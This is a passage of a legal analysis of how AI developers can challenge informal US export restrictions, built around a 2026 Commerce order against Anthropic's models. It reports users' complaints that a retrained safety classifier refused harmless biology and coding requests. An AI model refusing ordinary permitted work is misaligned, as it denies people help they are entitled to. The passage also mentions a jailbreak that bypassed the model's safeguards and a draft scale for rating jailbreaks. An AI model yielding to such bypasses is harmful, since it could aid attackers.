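The exclusion has an exception for fines, because Commerce must offer a company a formal hearing before it imposes a civil penalty. Anthropic could have obtained that hearing by keeping its foreign customers and waiting for Commerce to charge it, but no sensible lawyer would have advised this, because deliberately breaking an export order is a crime. Even an innocent mistake can be expensive. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle 53 alleged violations. According to BIS, its screening software flagged a recipient only if the name exactly matched one on a government list. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*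 (2022), the D.C. Circuit let Commerce hold the company liable without proving that FedEx knew it was helping anyone break the law. In *Sackett*, the Supreme Court spared the landowners a choice between obeying and risking penalties, but it did so under the APA provisions that section 4821 excludes.

Courts can still hear constitutional claims about decisions made under the 2018 Act. In 1991 ACUS, the federal advisory body on administrative procedure, concluded that licensing decisions under an earlier export statute with a similar exclusion were "final and unreviewable", but that would be too strong a description of the 2018 Act. In Webster v. Doe (1988), the CIA had dismissed an employee after he disclosed that he was gay. The Supreme Court held that he could not challenge the dismissal under the APA, because Congress had left such decisions to the agency's director, but it let his constitutional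 claims go ahead. Congress can bar such claims only by saying so clearly, and section 4821 does not mention the Constitution. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, relies on Webster to argue that companies can bring constitutional claims against BIS. Anthropic could therefore have sued over the missing evidence, or over retaliation if it had proof.

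### Ultra vires review

A company can also seek ultra vires review, in which a court decides whether an official acted wholly outside the powers Congress gave. Courts did this before the APA existed. The leading modern case is Leedom v. Kyne (1958). A statute barred the National Labor Relations Board from putting professional and other employees in one bargaining unit unless most of the professionals voted for it. The Board did so without a vote, and the Supreme Court allowed a lower court to intervene.

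Few agencies break a prohibition that plainly. FedEx argued for a less demanding test in export cases because section 4821 rules out only APA review, not other kinds of lawsuit. The D.C. Circuit rejected this, holding that "[g]arden-variety errors of law or fact are not enough". FedEx also suggested in a footnote that an act beyond Commerce's powers is not a "function" under the statute, so the bar on APA review would not cover it. The court said this merely repackaged the ultra vires claim.

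Eleven days later the same court, the D.C. Circuit, decided *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), the closest precedent for a challenge to the June order. In 2020 Commerce put Changji, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List for allegedly using forced labour. The list cuts foreign companies off from American exports. Changji denied the allegation. It also argued that the statute lets Commerce list companies only for reasons such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, and that human rights appear in a different paragraph.

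Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the D.C. Circuit's September opinion against Anthropic, rejected the argument. A general clause lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the statute, unless the law otherwise prohibits it. The paragraph Changji relied on does not mention human rights, so it does not prohibit a listing on that ground. Changji had used ordinary methods of interpreting a statute. Katsas accepted that these can settle a close case, but found that they could not establish the "clear and mandatory" prohibition that ultra vires review requires.

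The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) has since endorsed this approach in NRC v. Texas, a case about a licence to store spent nuclear fuel at a private site in Texas. The state and a local landowner argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no power to license storage away from a reactor. The Court found that they had tried to "dress up a typical statutory-authority argument as an ultra vires claim". It repeated the D.C. Circuit's comparison of such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

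Anthropic's objections to the June order would mostly fail this test, even the good ones:

- **Using a model online is not an export.** Anthropic probably has the better reading of the law, but this is the kind of typical statutory argument that failed in NRC v. Texas.
- **The rule on military intelligence cannot support a worldwide ban.** That rule is a BIS regulation, and in Changji the court doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations can ever support ultra vires review.
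- **Agencies never identified frontier models as an emerging technology.** The statute requires this step but does not expressly forbid controls on other technology, and the government would cite the general clause from Changji.
- **Models or their answers are "informational materials".** Congress did word this protection as a prohibition, which makes it the best match for Kyne. Unfortunately for Anthropic, nobody knows whether it covers AI models.

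Dong gives an example of a claim that fits the test much better. The export-control statute provides that "no fee may be charged" in connection with a licence application. In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia would get licences to sell certain chips to China if it paid the government 15 percent of the revenue. If Commerce offered an AI developer a licence on similar terms, the developer could cite a specific command that officials had broken.

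In 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, expects this to be a particular problem for agencies such as BIS, which rely on broad terms like "national security". But a company suing over an is-informed letter gains little from the change. The D.C. Circuit had already said that ultra vires review favours the agency more than Chevron did, and the Supreme Court decided NRC v. Texas a year after it ended Chevron deference.

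### Whose loss counts

A plaintiff also needs standing, which means an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Anthropic would have had no difficulty showing this, since Lutnick addressed the order to it. Other plaintiffs have to show that the official's conduct led a company to do something that injured them.

The leading case is Murthy v. Missouri (2024). Two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. Justice Barrett, writing for six justices, held that none of them had standing. The plaintiffs needed to link a particular restriction to a particular official's pressure on that platform, but the platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had restricted some of the plaintiffs before the communications at issue. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order covering future conduct,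 they also had to show that the same thing would probably happen to them again. In November 2024 a federal appeals court applied Murthy and held that the plaintiffs in a similar suit by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. also lacked standing.

Suppose a software firm had planned to use GPT-5.6 on 26 June and had to wait until 9 July. It would have better evidence than the Murthy plaintiffs, since OpenAI publicly confirmed the officials' request. It would still struggle to get an injunction, because the delay is over and the firm would have to predict another one.

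Customers are better placed to sue when the government has given their supplier a binding order. In Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA (2025), fuel producers challenged federal approval of California rules that made carmakers sell more electric cars. The Supreme Court let them sue, even though the rules applied only to carmakers, because fewer petrol cars would predictably mean lower fuel sales. An AI company's customers can similarly argue that the company will predictably obey an order to block foreigners.

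Dong, writing about chip exports five months before the June order, found many possible plaintiffs, including customers, competitors and states that lose tax revenue. A trade association can also sue if one of its members could, and Dong mentions the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Suing through an association could suit a developer that fears annoying the government, though the association would probably have to explain how the order had hurt at least one member.

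### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The one known lawsuit against the June order came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech. The company, based in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It depends on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, eleven days after the letter. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* lists Lutnick among the defendants.

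Legion said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It alleged that the order exceeded three statutes: the 2018 export-control act, the APA, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which is the main basis for American sanctions. According to Harvard Law Review, Legion argued that the sanctions statute's protection for informational materials covered Fable 5. It also argued that no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud.

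Legion tried to connect its loss to the government by writing that Anthropic "took no independent action to restrict Legion's access", as quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. That is persuasive for the Canadian developers, whom the letter covered directly. The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Legion's American staff, so the government could have answered that Anthropic chose to do so. After Diamond, Legion could reply that this choice was predictable because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in an afternoon.

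Legion asked the court to vacate the order and to issue a preliminary injunction stopping the government from enforcing it in the meantime. It described its harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion had a legal reason to call the harm existential, because courts in Washington do not usually treat lost money as irreparable harm unless the loss threatens the survival of the business. Legion therefore argued that AI develops so fast that a company cannot catch up after a suspension.

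Anthropic did not join the case. When asked about it, the company said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter, The Next Web and Bloomberg reported. Anthropic was still negotiating with the officials Legion was suing.

On 30 June, a week after Legion sued, Lutnick withdrew the restrictions. The government normally has 60 days to answer a complaint, so it had not yet needed to defend the order. Legion then dropped the suit. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm, dates the press coverage to the end of July. Shutzer, one of the firm's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

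If the order had lasted, Legion would probably have lost its statutory claims. Section 4821 was an obstacle to its APA claim, and it had sued in Washington, D.C., where the FedEx and Changji decisions bind the trial judge. Legion could also have sued in northern California, where it is based and those decisions aren't binding, though NRC v. Texas applies in both places.

A fair-procedure claim would have been harder for Legion than for Anthropic. In O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center (1980), the government withdrew a nursing home's approval for public funding, and residents who would have to move demanded a hearing. The Supreme Court held that they had no constitutional right to one, because the government had acted against the home and affected them only indirectly. Legion could have tried to distinguish its case from O'Bannon by arguing that Lutnick's letter expressly restricted foreign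 users, which included Legion's Canadian developers.

### Mootness

A federal court dismisses a case as moot when no live dispute remains. Legion had asked the court to lift an order that no longer existed, so the government would have had a simple argument for dismissal.

Judges make an exception when a defendant stops voluntarily, because otherwise it could stop whenever it was about to lose and start again afterwards. The Supreme Court applied the exception to a national security case in FBI v. Fikre (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, sued over his place on the No Fly List, and the government then took him off it. An official declared that the government would not put him back "based on the currently available information". The Court unanimously held that this was not enough, because the government had to show that it could not reasonably be expected to repeat its conduct, and it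 had not promised to keep Fikre off the list if he did the same things again.

Lutnick's June withdrawal similarly left Commerce room to repeat the order, because it referred only to the risks "now presented". Anthropic could have cited that wording, along with Kessler's July testimony about the tools BIS still had, to argue that the dispute was still live. The government's best reply would have been that Anthropic had retrained its safeguards, so if the order was about one bypass that no longer worked, Commerce had no reason to repeat it.

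An older export case ended in the government's favour. A weapons company sued the State Department over its policy of denying the company export licences. In April 2007, while the company's appeal was pending, the Department wrote that it would end the policy and consider applications case by case. Less than a month later, the D.C. Circuit dismissed the appeal as moot in *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007). The court also vacated the lower court's ruling and left open whether the APA applies to licence denials under the arms-export statute. It noted that U.S. Ordnance had "pointed to nothing" to suggest that the Department would resume the policy. An AI developer could point to Kessler's testimony, and since *Fikre* the government clearly carries the burden of proof on that question.

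Another exception covers disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The plaintiff must show that such disputes end before a court can decide them and that the same plaintiff will probably face another. The June order lasted 18 days, and in Kingdomware v. United States (2016) the Supreme Court considered even two years too short. Because Anthropic keeps releasing powerful models, it could reasonably expect another dispute with BIS. Legion would have had to predict that BIS would again restrict a model Legion depended on.

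Legion ended the case before a judge could consider any of this. It had its model back, and continuing would have meant paying lawyers for a ruling that might mainly benefit other companies.

### What a judge could order

In an ordinary APA case, a court that rules against the agency usually vacates its decision, which cancels it for everyone. Legion asked for this, but courts get that power from one of the APA sections that section 4821 excludes. In FedEx, the D.C. Circuit described ultra vires review as a way to obtain an injunction, a court order requiring officials to stop.

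Lawyers can ask for a preliminary injunction within days, which matters when a restriction may last only weeks. The plaintiff has to show that it will probably win, that it will suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the injunction would serve the public interest. Changji failed to show that it would probably win. In June, the public interest would also have been hard to show, because officials were warning of cyberattacks while Anthropic was calling the bypass minor.

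An injunction may also help only the plaintiff. In Trump v. CASA (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts generally may not grant an injunction broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. If Legion had won, a judge might only have barred Commerce from penalising Anthropic for serving Legion. Anthropic could then have reopened Fable 5 to that one law-software company. A suit by Anthropic itself could have restored access for everyone.

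A company that wins a claim about unfair procedure may get a fairer procedure without getting the decision reversed. Ralls won the right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but the D.C. Circuit did not give it back its wind farms. Even a right to see and answer such evidence could have been valuable to Anthropic in June.

A court can instead declare what the law is without ordering anyone to do anything. For the AI industry, a declaration that online access is not an export would be more useful than ending one order, because other developers could cite it when BIS wrote to them. But a court can issue a declaration only in a live dispute, so the government can usually avoid one by withdrawing the order early.

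Money is the least likely remedy. The federal government is immune from damages claims unless Congress has consented to them, and the consent Congress gave in the APA expressly excludes money damages. A separate statute allows some claims for wrongful acts by federal employees, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement, as a decision to restrict an AI model surely does. Suing Lutnick personally would be no easier, because the Supreme Court has almost stopped allowing new kinds of constitutional damages claims against federal officials, especially in national security cases.

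The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and a company could seek it in the Court of Federal Claims. But that court generally compensates only for acts the government had authority to carry out, which is hard to reconcile with an argument that Commerce had no authority. Courts have also been reluctant to treat lost foreign trade as a taking. Anthropic and its customers therefore had little prospect of recovering what they lost in those 18 days, even if a judge found the order unlawful.

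The lack of damages makes mootness more of a problem. A plaintiff with a valid damages claim can continue after the defendant stops the challenged conduct, because it is still owed something. The Supreme Court held in Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski (2021) that a claim for one dollar can be enough, but that case was against state college officials, and federal immunity usually bars even a one-dollar claim.

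### How far judges defer on national security

Judges also give the government extra latitude when it cites national security. In FedEx, the D.C. Circuit said it had to give "substantial deference" to Commerce's reading of the export-control statute, on top of the strict test for ultra vires claims. It reasoned that Congress and the executive know more about foreign threats than judges do. That reasoning is sensible for judging whether Chinese military intelligence could exploit a model, but less convincing for deciding whether a payroll program sent to Toronto counts as an export, which requires reading a definition.

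Judges still disagree about how much weight to give a bare claim of national security. In the Pentagon litigation, Judge Lin wrote that the "empty invocation" of national security was "not a blank check" to punish critics, Axios reported, while the D.C. Circuit panel accepted the Pentagon's security grounds.

Courts defer least when they can decide a case without assessing the threat. Ralls won even though the D.C. Circuit never questioned the president's view that the wind farms were a security risk. A developer that receives the next is-informed letter would be wise to build its case the same way, leading with a constitutional claim about the missing evidence and then arguing over what "export" means. It would also need to ask for a preliminary injunction within days, before BIS can withdraw the letter.

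## What a company can do outside court

Anthropic negotiated with the officials who had restricted Fable 5 and got it back on sale in under three weeks, probably faster than it could have won a lawsuit. In return, it made commitments that no published rule required.

### The talks of June 2026

Over the weekend of 13 and 14 June, Anthropic sent three senior technical staff to Washington, according to Quartz (2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal. They were Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher; Logan Graham, whose team evaluates models for risks; and Dave Orr, the head of safeguards. Friday's calls had mostly been between executives and cabinet members, but these three could discuss the actual prompts with government researchers.

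Anthropic representatives met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Holds Talks With US in Bid to Lift Curbs* (2026) reported. Staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director took part, and Lutnick dialled in from the G7 summit in France, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. Commerce was willing to restore Fable 5 for consumers if Anthropic resolved the jailbreak concerns. This gave Anthropic a condition it could try to meet, but it still disputed that the concerns were valid, and the meeting ended without agreement.

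In a letter on Sunday 14 June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the government to lift its order against Anthropic, arguing that the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them (Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026)). They also asked the government to commit to a new process for assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*, which reported more than 120 signatories. There is no public evidence that the letter changed any official's mind, and the order stayed fully in force for another twelve days.

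Commerce relaxed the controls on 26 June. Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, citing "significant progress" in what Semafor described as intense, daily talks. He let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 but left the controls on Fable 5 in place. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", which he did not explain, and that he could change the list of approved institutions "at any time".

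Anthropic spent those two weeks reviewing the bypass with the government and Amazon, and training the classifier that now blocks it. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. According to DW, which cites a copy seen by Reuters, his letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

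Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Within days some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic had warned that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### What each side gave up

Anthropic changed its product to fix a bypass it considered minor, and paying customers got a somewhat less useful model. It also publicly promised more than Lutnick's letter listed. It would give government testers expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also assign technical staff to work with the testers, provide computing power for government research, and share its threat reports before publication. Anthropic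 said some of this continued existing work, so not all of it was a concession.

The government dropped the licence requirement without making Anthropic apply for one. It also accepted a fix for one technique, although officials had reportedly worried about the wider danger of somebody unlocking Mythos's abilities. But it did not concede that the order had been mistaken or unlawful. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

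Anthropic at least ended up with a written list of what officials wanted, which it did not have on 12 June, but the list is not very precise. Commerce may restore the controls if it decides that Anthropic has not been "proactive" enough about security, and a company cannot easily tell whether it has met that standard.

Other developers learned even less, because the settlement set no standard for the industry. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and later published its own draft scale. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

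1. how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
2. how many kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
4. how easily someone can find or obtain it.

Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things. Such a scale could have given participants in the June talks a common vocabulary, but nobody is required to follow it. Anthropic asked for binding rules, "codified in strong regulation and applied equally" to frontier developers.

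### Other routes, and who decides them

Anthropic could negotiate quickly because its executives had access to cabinet members and because government agencies wanted to use its models. A smaller developer may have neither advantage and would have to try the other routes, several of which work badly when there is no published rule.

| Route | Who decides | How long it takes | Fit where no rule exists |
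|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the demand in writing | The official who made it | Hours, if the official agrees | Good |
| Apply for an export licence | BIS, with other departments | Up to 90 days on paper, with pauses | Poor; only useful after a letter |
| Request an advisory opinion | BIS | 30 days on paper | Fair before a launch, poor in a crisis |
| Appeal under Part 756 | The head of BIS | No fixed deadline | Fair, but only after a formal decision |
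| Petition for a rule | BIS | No deadline | Good in principle, slow in practice |
| Complain to Congress | Members and committees | Weeks or months | Good for questions, weak for relief |
| Go public | Nobody | Hours | Good, but risky |

A company can ask officials to put a demand in writing, which takes little effort and can settle facts that people will later dispute. On 18 June, four House members asked Lutnick when officials had first raised concerns with Anthropic, through what channel, and whether they had asked for a voluntary pause (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). A short email on 12 June would have recorded most of the answers. But a clear written demand also gives the company actual notice of what officials expect, which weakens any later complaint about unfair surprise. The official may also respond to the request with a formal order.

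A licence application makes sense only once BIS has imposed a licence requirement. Part 750 of the export regulations requires BIS to resolve an application, or refer it to the president, within 90 days, though various delays don't count towards that limit. A model can lose much of its commercial value in that time, and applications under the military-intelligence rule start with a presumption of denial. But applying could get a company a better explanation for the refusal of one licence than Anthropic got for the order itself. Before refusing a licence, BIS must send the applicant a notice giving the legal basis and, as far as national security allows, the specific considerations behind the decision. The applicant then has 20 days to respond.

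An advisory opinion is BIS's written answer to a question about how its regulations apply. A developer could describe its online service before launch and ask whether foreign customers need a licence. The answer would interpret the existing regulations, but an is-informed letter could add a new requirement the next day. As Mayer Brown notes, industry relied widely on the BIS opinions about remote access, but they did not stop Lutnick from restricting Fable 5. A company that had asked would at least have a strong defence against penalties for what it did before receiving such a letter.

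Part 756 lets anyone "directly and adversely affected" by an administrative action of BIS appeal to the under secretary who heads it. The company has 45 days to file, and the under secretary may hold an informal hearing. The decision remains in force during the appeal unless the under secretary grants a stay. The procedure probably covers an is-informed letter, since it excludes regulations and penalty cases but not individual licence requirements. It would not cover a telephone call. In Anthropic's case, the under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, would have had to decide whether his superior, Lutnick, had been wrong. An appeal might still be worth filing, because it lets the company put its evidence on record and ask for a written decision.

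The Administrative Procedure Act ordinarily gives people a right to petition an agency for a rule, but Congress exempted export controls from that provision too. A company may still ask BIS for a rule, such as one that sets a published threshold for dangerous cyber abilities and a minimum period for repairing a flaw before BIS restricts a model. BIS can take years to answer, or never answer. A petition is more useful for a trade association planning ahead than for a company whose model is offline, and the association's members might not like the rule they get.

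### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress can ask questions that a company might hesitate to ask. In a bipartisan letter of 18 June, House members asked what criteria would lead Commerce to lift the requirement, how long that would take, and who in the administration would decide, and they requested an answer by 26 June. Lutnick relaxed the order that day, but he cited Anthropic's progress in his letter to the company, and no public evidence connects his decision to the House letter.

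On 3 August five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, sent six senior officials a letter with nine questions (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Two of the questions concern unwritten expectations. The senators asked what process a company has for rebutting the government's case, including notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines and an appeal. They also asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a developer, formally or informally, to change a model or face possible export controls, and how officials record such demands.

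The senators requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. No reply had become public by early December. The senators could not compel a reply because their party did not control the Senate's committees in August. Kessler answered some of the members' questions about how BIS had made the order when he testified in July, which suggests that a hearing works better than a letter, although even a good answer does not return a product to the market.

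Publicity has a similar weakness, and it can also provoke officials. Anthropic had good reason to be careful after its public quarrel with the Pentagon. It disputed the jailbreak finding in its 12 June statement, but by the end of the month it was writing about a "constructive resolution". The security experts could be blunter because they were not negotiating with Lutnick. A company is probably wise to publish technical evidence that others can check, and to leave attacks on officials' motives to other people.

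### Disclosure as a remedy

A developer that cannot find out what standard officials are applying may want to get the document containing it more than to reverse one decision. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records. If an agency refuses and the requester sues, a judge decides the matter afresh, and the agency must justify withholding each record. Congress did not exempt export controls from FOIA.

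Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works on democratic institutions, filed public records requests about the government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. It sent them on 7 August to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, BIS and the Treasury, asking for the framework's text, participants, terms of participation and legal authority. The requests also covered GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July. Protect Democracy asked for quick processing because developers release new models every few weeks and information about the review goes stale. The cyber director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources", according to a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026).

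Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction to speed up disclosure. Its *Complaint* (2026) sought only the procedure around the classified tests and thresholds, not the tests or thresholds themselves. It argued that companies inside the arrangement "cannot know what is asked of them" and that those outside cannot know why. That is an overstatement for the companies that officials briefed, though they reportedly found the main terms unclear. A week later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026).

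In September the two sides reached an agreement in the lawsuit, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Its letter of 30 October withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the accompanying index:

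| Records | Length | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a cybersecurity statute, and privilege |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 pages | Privilege |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security, the same statute, and confidential business information |

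The national-security ground is hard to reconcile with what officials said earlier. That exemption covers only properly classified information, but the complaint quotes an unnamed White House official who, asked about the framework in August, said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified the text since then. Classification rules allow this after someone requests a document, but only document by document and under a senior official's direction. A judge would probably want to know when any classification took place, and whether everyone at the August briefing had a security clearance.

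The privilege claim also looks weak for the finished framework, though it is stronger for the draft order. The exemption mainly protects internal advice given before a decision, and the Supreme Court held in NLRB v. Sears (1975) that agencies may not use it to hide the rules they actually apply. Officials had also shared the framework's terms with outside companies.

The government's case is strongest for the trusted partners' names, which it says came from confidential customer lists. But even the index is informative. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, it describes the messages as identifying partners "cleared" for early access. The earliest message dates from the day before OpenAI's limited preview. That suggests officials were approving names as well as receiving them. The government also cites the draft executive order as its record of the legal authority for the framework, which suggests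 that its search found no separate legal memorandum.

Bot Mutiny found no ruling on any of these grounds as of 6 November. FOIA is therefore too slow to save a launch, but a win would help every developer, including those too small or too cautious to file a request themselves. It would reveal less about how BIS treats a developer's rivals, because the export-control statute keeps licence applications and requests for opinions confidential.

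### A call on a Friday

Suppose a developer released a model on Tuesday and earns $2 million a day from it. At 2 pm on Friday a Commerce Department official calls, says somebody has bypassed the model's safeguards, and asks the developer to withdraw it that evening. The official cites no law and sends no evidence.

| Choice | Cost | Legal position | Risk of reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | All sales, with no end date | Weak; there is no order to challenge, and customers may object that no law required the withdrawal | Low |
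| Ask for written grounds and limit risky uses meanwhile | Some sales and a weekend of engineering | Good; the developer has a record and has shown care | Moderate; officials may take questions as a refusal |
| Refuse | Nothing at first, then possibly all sales | The developer breaks no law until an order arrives, and can then challenge the order | High, judging by June |

A developer might comply even if it thinks an order unlikely, because an order could cost far more than complying. Suppose that withdrawing the model for three days would satisfy officials and cost $6 million, while refusing might bring an order that lasts 18 days, as in June, and costs $36 million. Refusing is then more expensive on average if the chance of an order is above one in six.

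A longer withdrawal changes the answer. A withdrawal of 13 days, as long as OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6, would cost this developer $26 million, and refusing would have the lower expected cost unless the chance of an order exceeded about 72 percent. The developer therefore needs an end date more than almost anything else, but an official who phones may not have one.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that the official is right. If the bypass lets people use the model to attack hospitals, the developer should take the model down whether or not any law requires it. Its engineers need the prompts to check whether it does, so asking for them is also the responsible thing to do.

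The middle course is usually best. Within the hour, the developer should email the official to confirm the call and ask whether this is a request or an order, what law and evidence it rests on, what fix would be enough, and when the restriction would end. The email should also offer something immediate, such as sending all cybersecurity questions to a weaker model over the weekend and putting engineers on a call that evening. A fix or a pause would reportedly have averted the June order, so a visible first step may matter as much as the developer's argument.

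Each of the other two choices makes sense in some cases. If the developer can reproduce a serious bypass and cannot block it quickly, it should withdraw the model and record that it did so for its own safety reasons. If the official objects to the model's political answers or to something the chief executive said, the developer has good grounds to refuse, because its First Amendment protection is strongest in those cases.

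If a formal letter still arrives at 5 pm, the developer should obey it, since a deliberate breach is a crime. That evening it should ask BIS for the evidence and a stay while its lawyers prepare a request for an injunction. It would lose much less if it had built a way to verify American customers before the launch, because it could keep serving them while it argued about the rest.

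## How other legal systems treat unwritten expectations

Japan regulates informal government requests by statute, so an official who telephones a developer with a request usually has to put it in writing. US federal officials have no such general duty. Britain, the European Union, India and China mostly regulate what officials do after making a request.

### Japan's rules on administrative guidance

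Japan's Administrative Procedure Act, passed in 1993, has a chapter on "administrative guidance". This means an attempt by a government body, acting within its responsibilities, to get a particular person to do or not do something without a formal decision. Four articles matter most to an AI developer:

- Under Article 32, guidance depends on voluntary cooperation, and officials may not treat anyone worse for refusing it.
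- Under Article 34, officials who cannot use a licensing power, or do not intend to, may not force compliance by pointing to it.
- Under Article 35, officials must state the purpose and content of the guidance and who is responsible for it. If they mention a licensing power, they must also cite the provision, its conditions and why the case meets them. A person who receives guidance orally can ask for all this in writing.
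- Under Article 36, officials who want the same thing from several companies must publish guidelines first.

The last two duties have an exception for special administrative difficulties. But a Japanese official who told a developer that the ministry had tools to limit its exports would normally have to explain which tools and why they applied.

The act has a gap that matters for AI because Article 3 excludes guidance whose direct purpose is to collect information that officials need for their work. A request for early access to a model for government testing might well fall under that exclusion, but a request to withdraw the model would not.

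Japanese courts had begun to limit guidance before the act. In a 1985 case from Tokyo's Shinagawa ward, officials held back a building permit while they urged a developer to settle with the neighbours. The Supreme Court held that officials could delay the permit while the developer cooperated, but ordinarily had to decide on it once the developer had clearly refused. In 2005 the Court let someone planning to open a hospital challenge a governor's "recommendation" to drop the plan. Ignoring the recommendation broke no law, but it would almost certainly have kept the hospital out of the public health insurance system. An AI company could use that case to challenge a request if officials reliably refuse licences to companies that don't comply.

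### The Sora 2 request

OpenAI released Sora 2, which generates short videos, on 30 September 2025, and users soon made clips of Japanese anime characters. The Cabinet Office asked OpenAI on 6 October to prevent copyright infringement, and the minister responsible, Minoru Kiuchi, announced the request that Friday, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). Digital minister Masaaki Taira then said on television that the government wanted OpenAI to get copyright owners' permission in advance instead of leaving them to object. The Japan Times (2025) reports that Taira also said OpenAI had met a further request to provide a way to have content deleted.

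heise online's *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos* objects that Japan had no legal basis for its demand. It would have needed one for an order, but guidance only has to fall within the office's responsibilities, and copyright policy did. OpenAI was free to refuse and could have asked for the request in writing. There is no public sign that it did either, so the case does not show whether officials would have respected a refusal.

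The closest thing to a threat came from Akihisa Shiozaki, a ruling-party politician, who suggested that the government could invoke Article 16 of Japan's new AI law if violations continued, The Decoder reported. Article 16 lets the government investigate and give guidance or advice, but it carries no penalty. OpenAI may have had other reasons to change course. Sam Altman had written on 3 October, before the Cabinet Office made its request, that copyright owners would get more control over their characters.

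Japan's government has since put in writing what it wants from the whole industry on intellectual property. By 1 September 2026 it had adopted guidelines, as Amber V (2026) reports in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data*. The guidelines urge developers to disclose how they collect training data but are not legally binding, according to Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*.

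Japan is moving from guidance to binding rules for dangerous AI abilities. In November a Cabinet Office working group discussed a draft that combined a duty to take safety measures, reports to the government, official recommendations, and orders backed by penalties. *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026) reports that the duty would cover only AI above a certain level of performance, which the group had not yet set. One member warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether they were covered. On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill that would require providers of advanced AI services to guard against cyberattacks, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Shiozaki, now a state minister at the Cabinet Office, is helping to lead the review.

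### The United Kingdom: secret policies and broken promises

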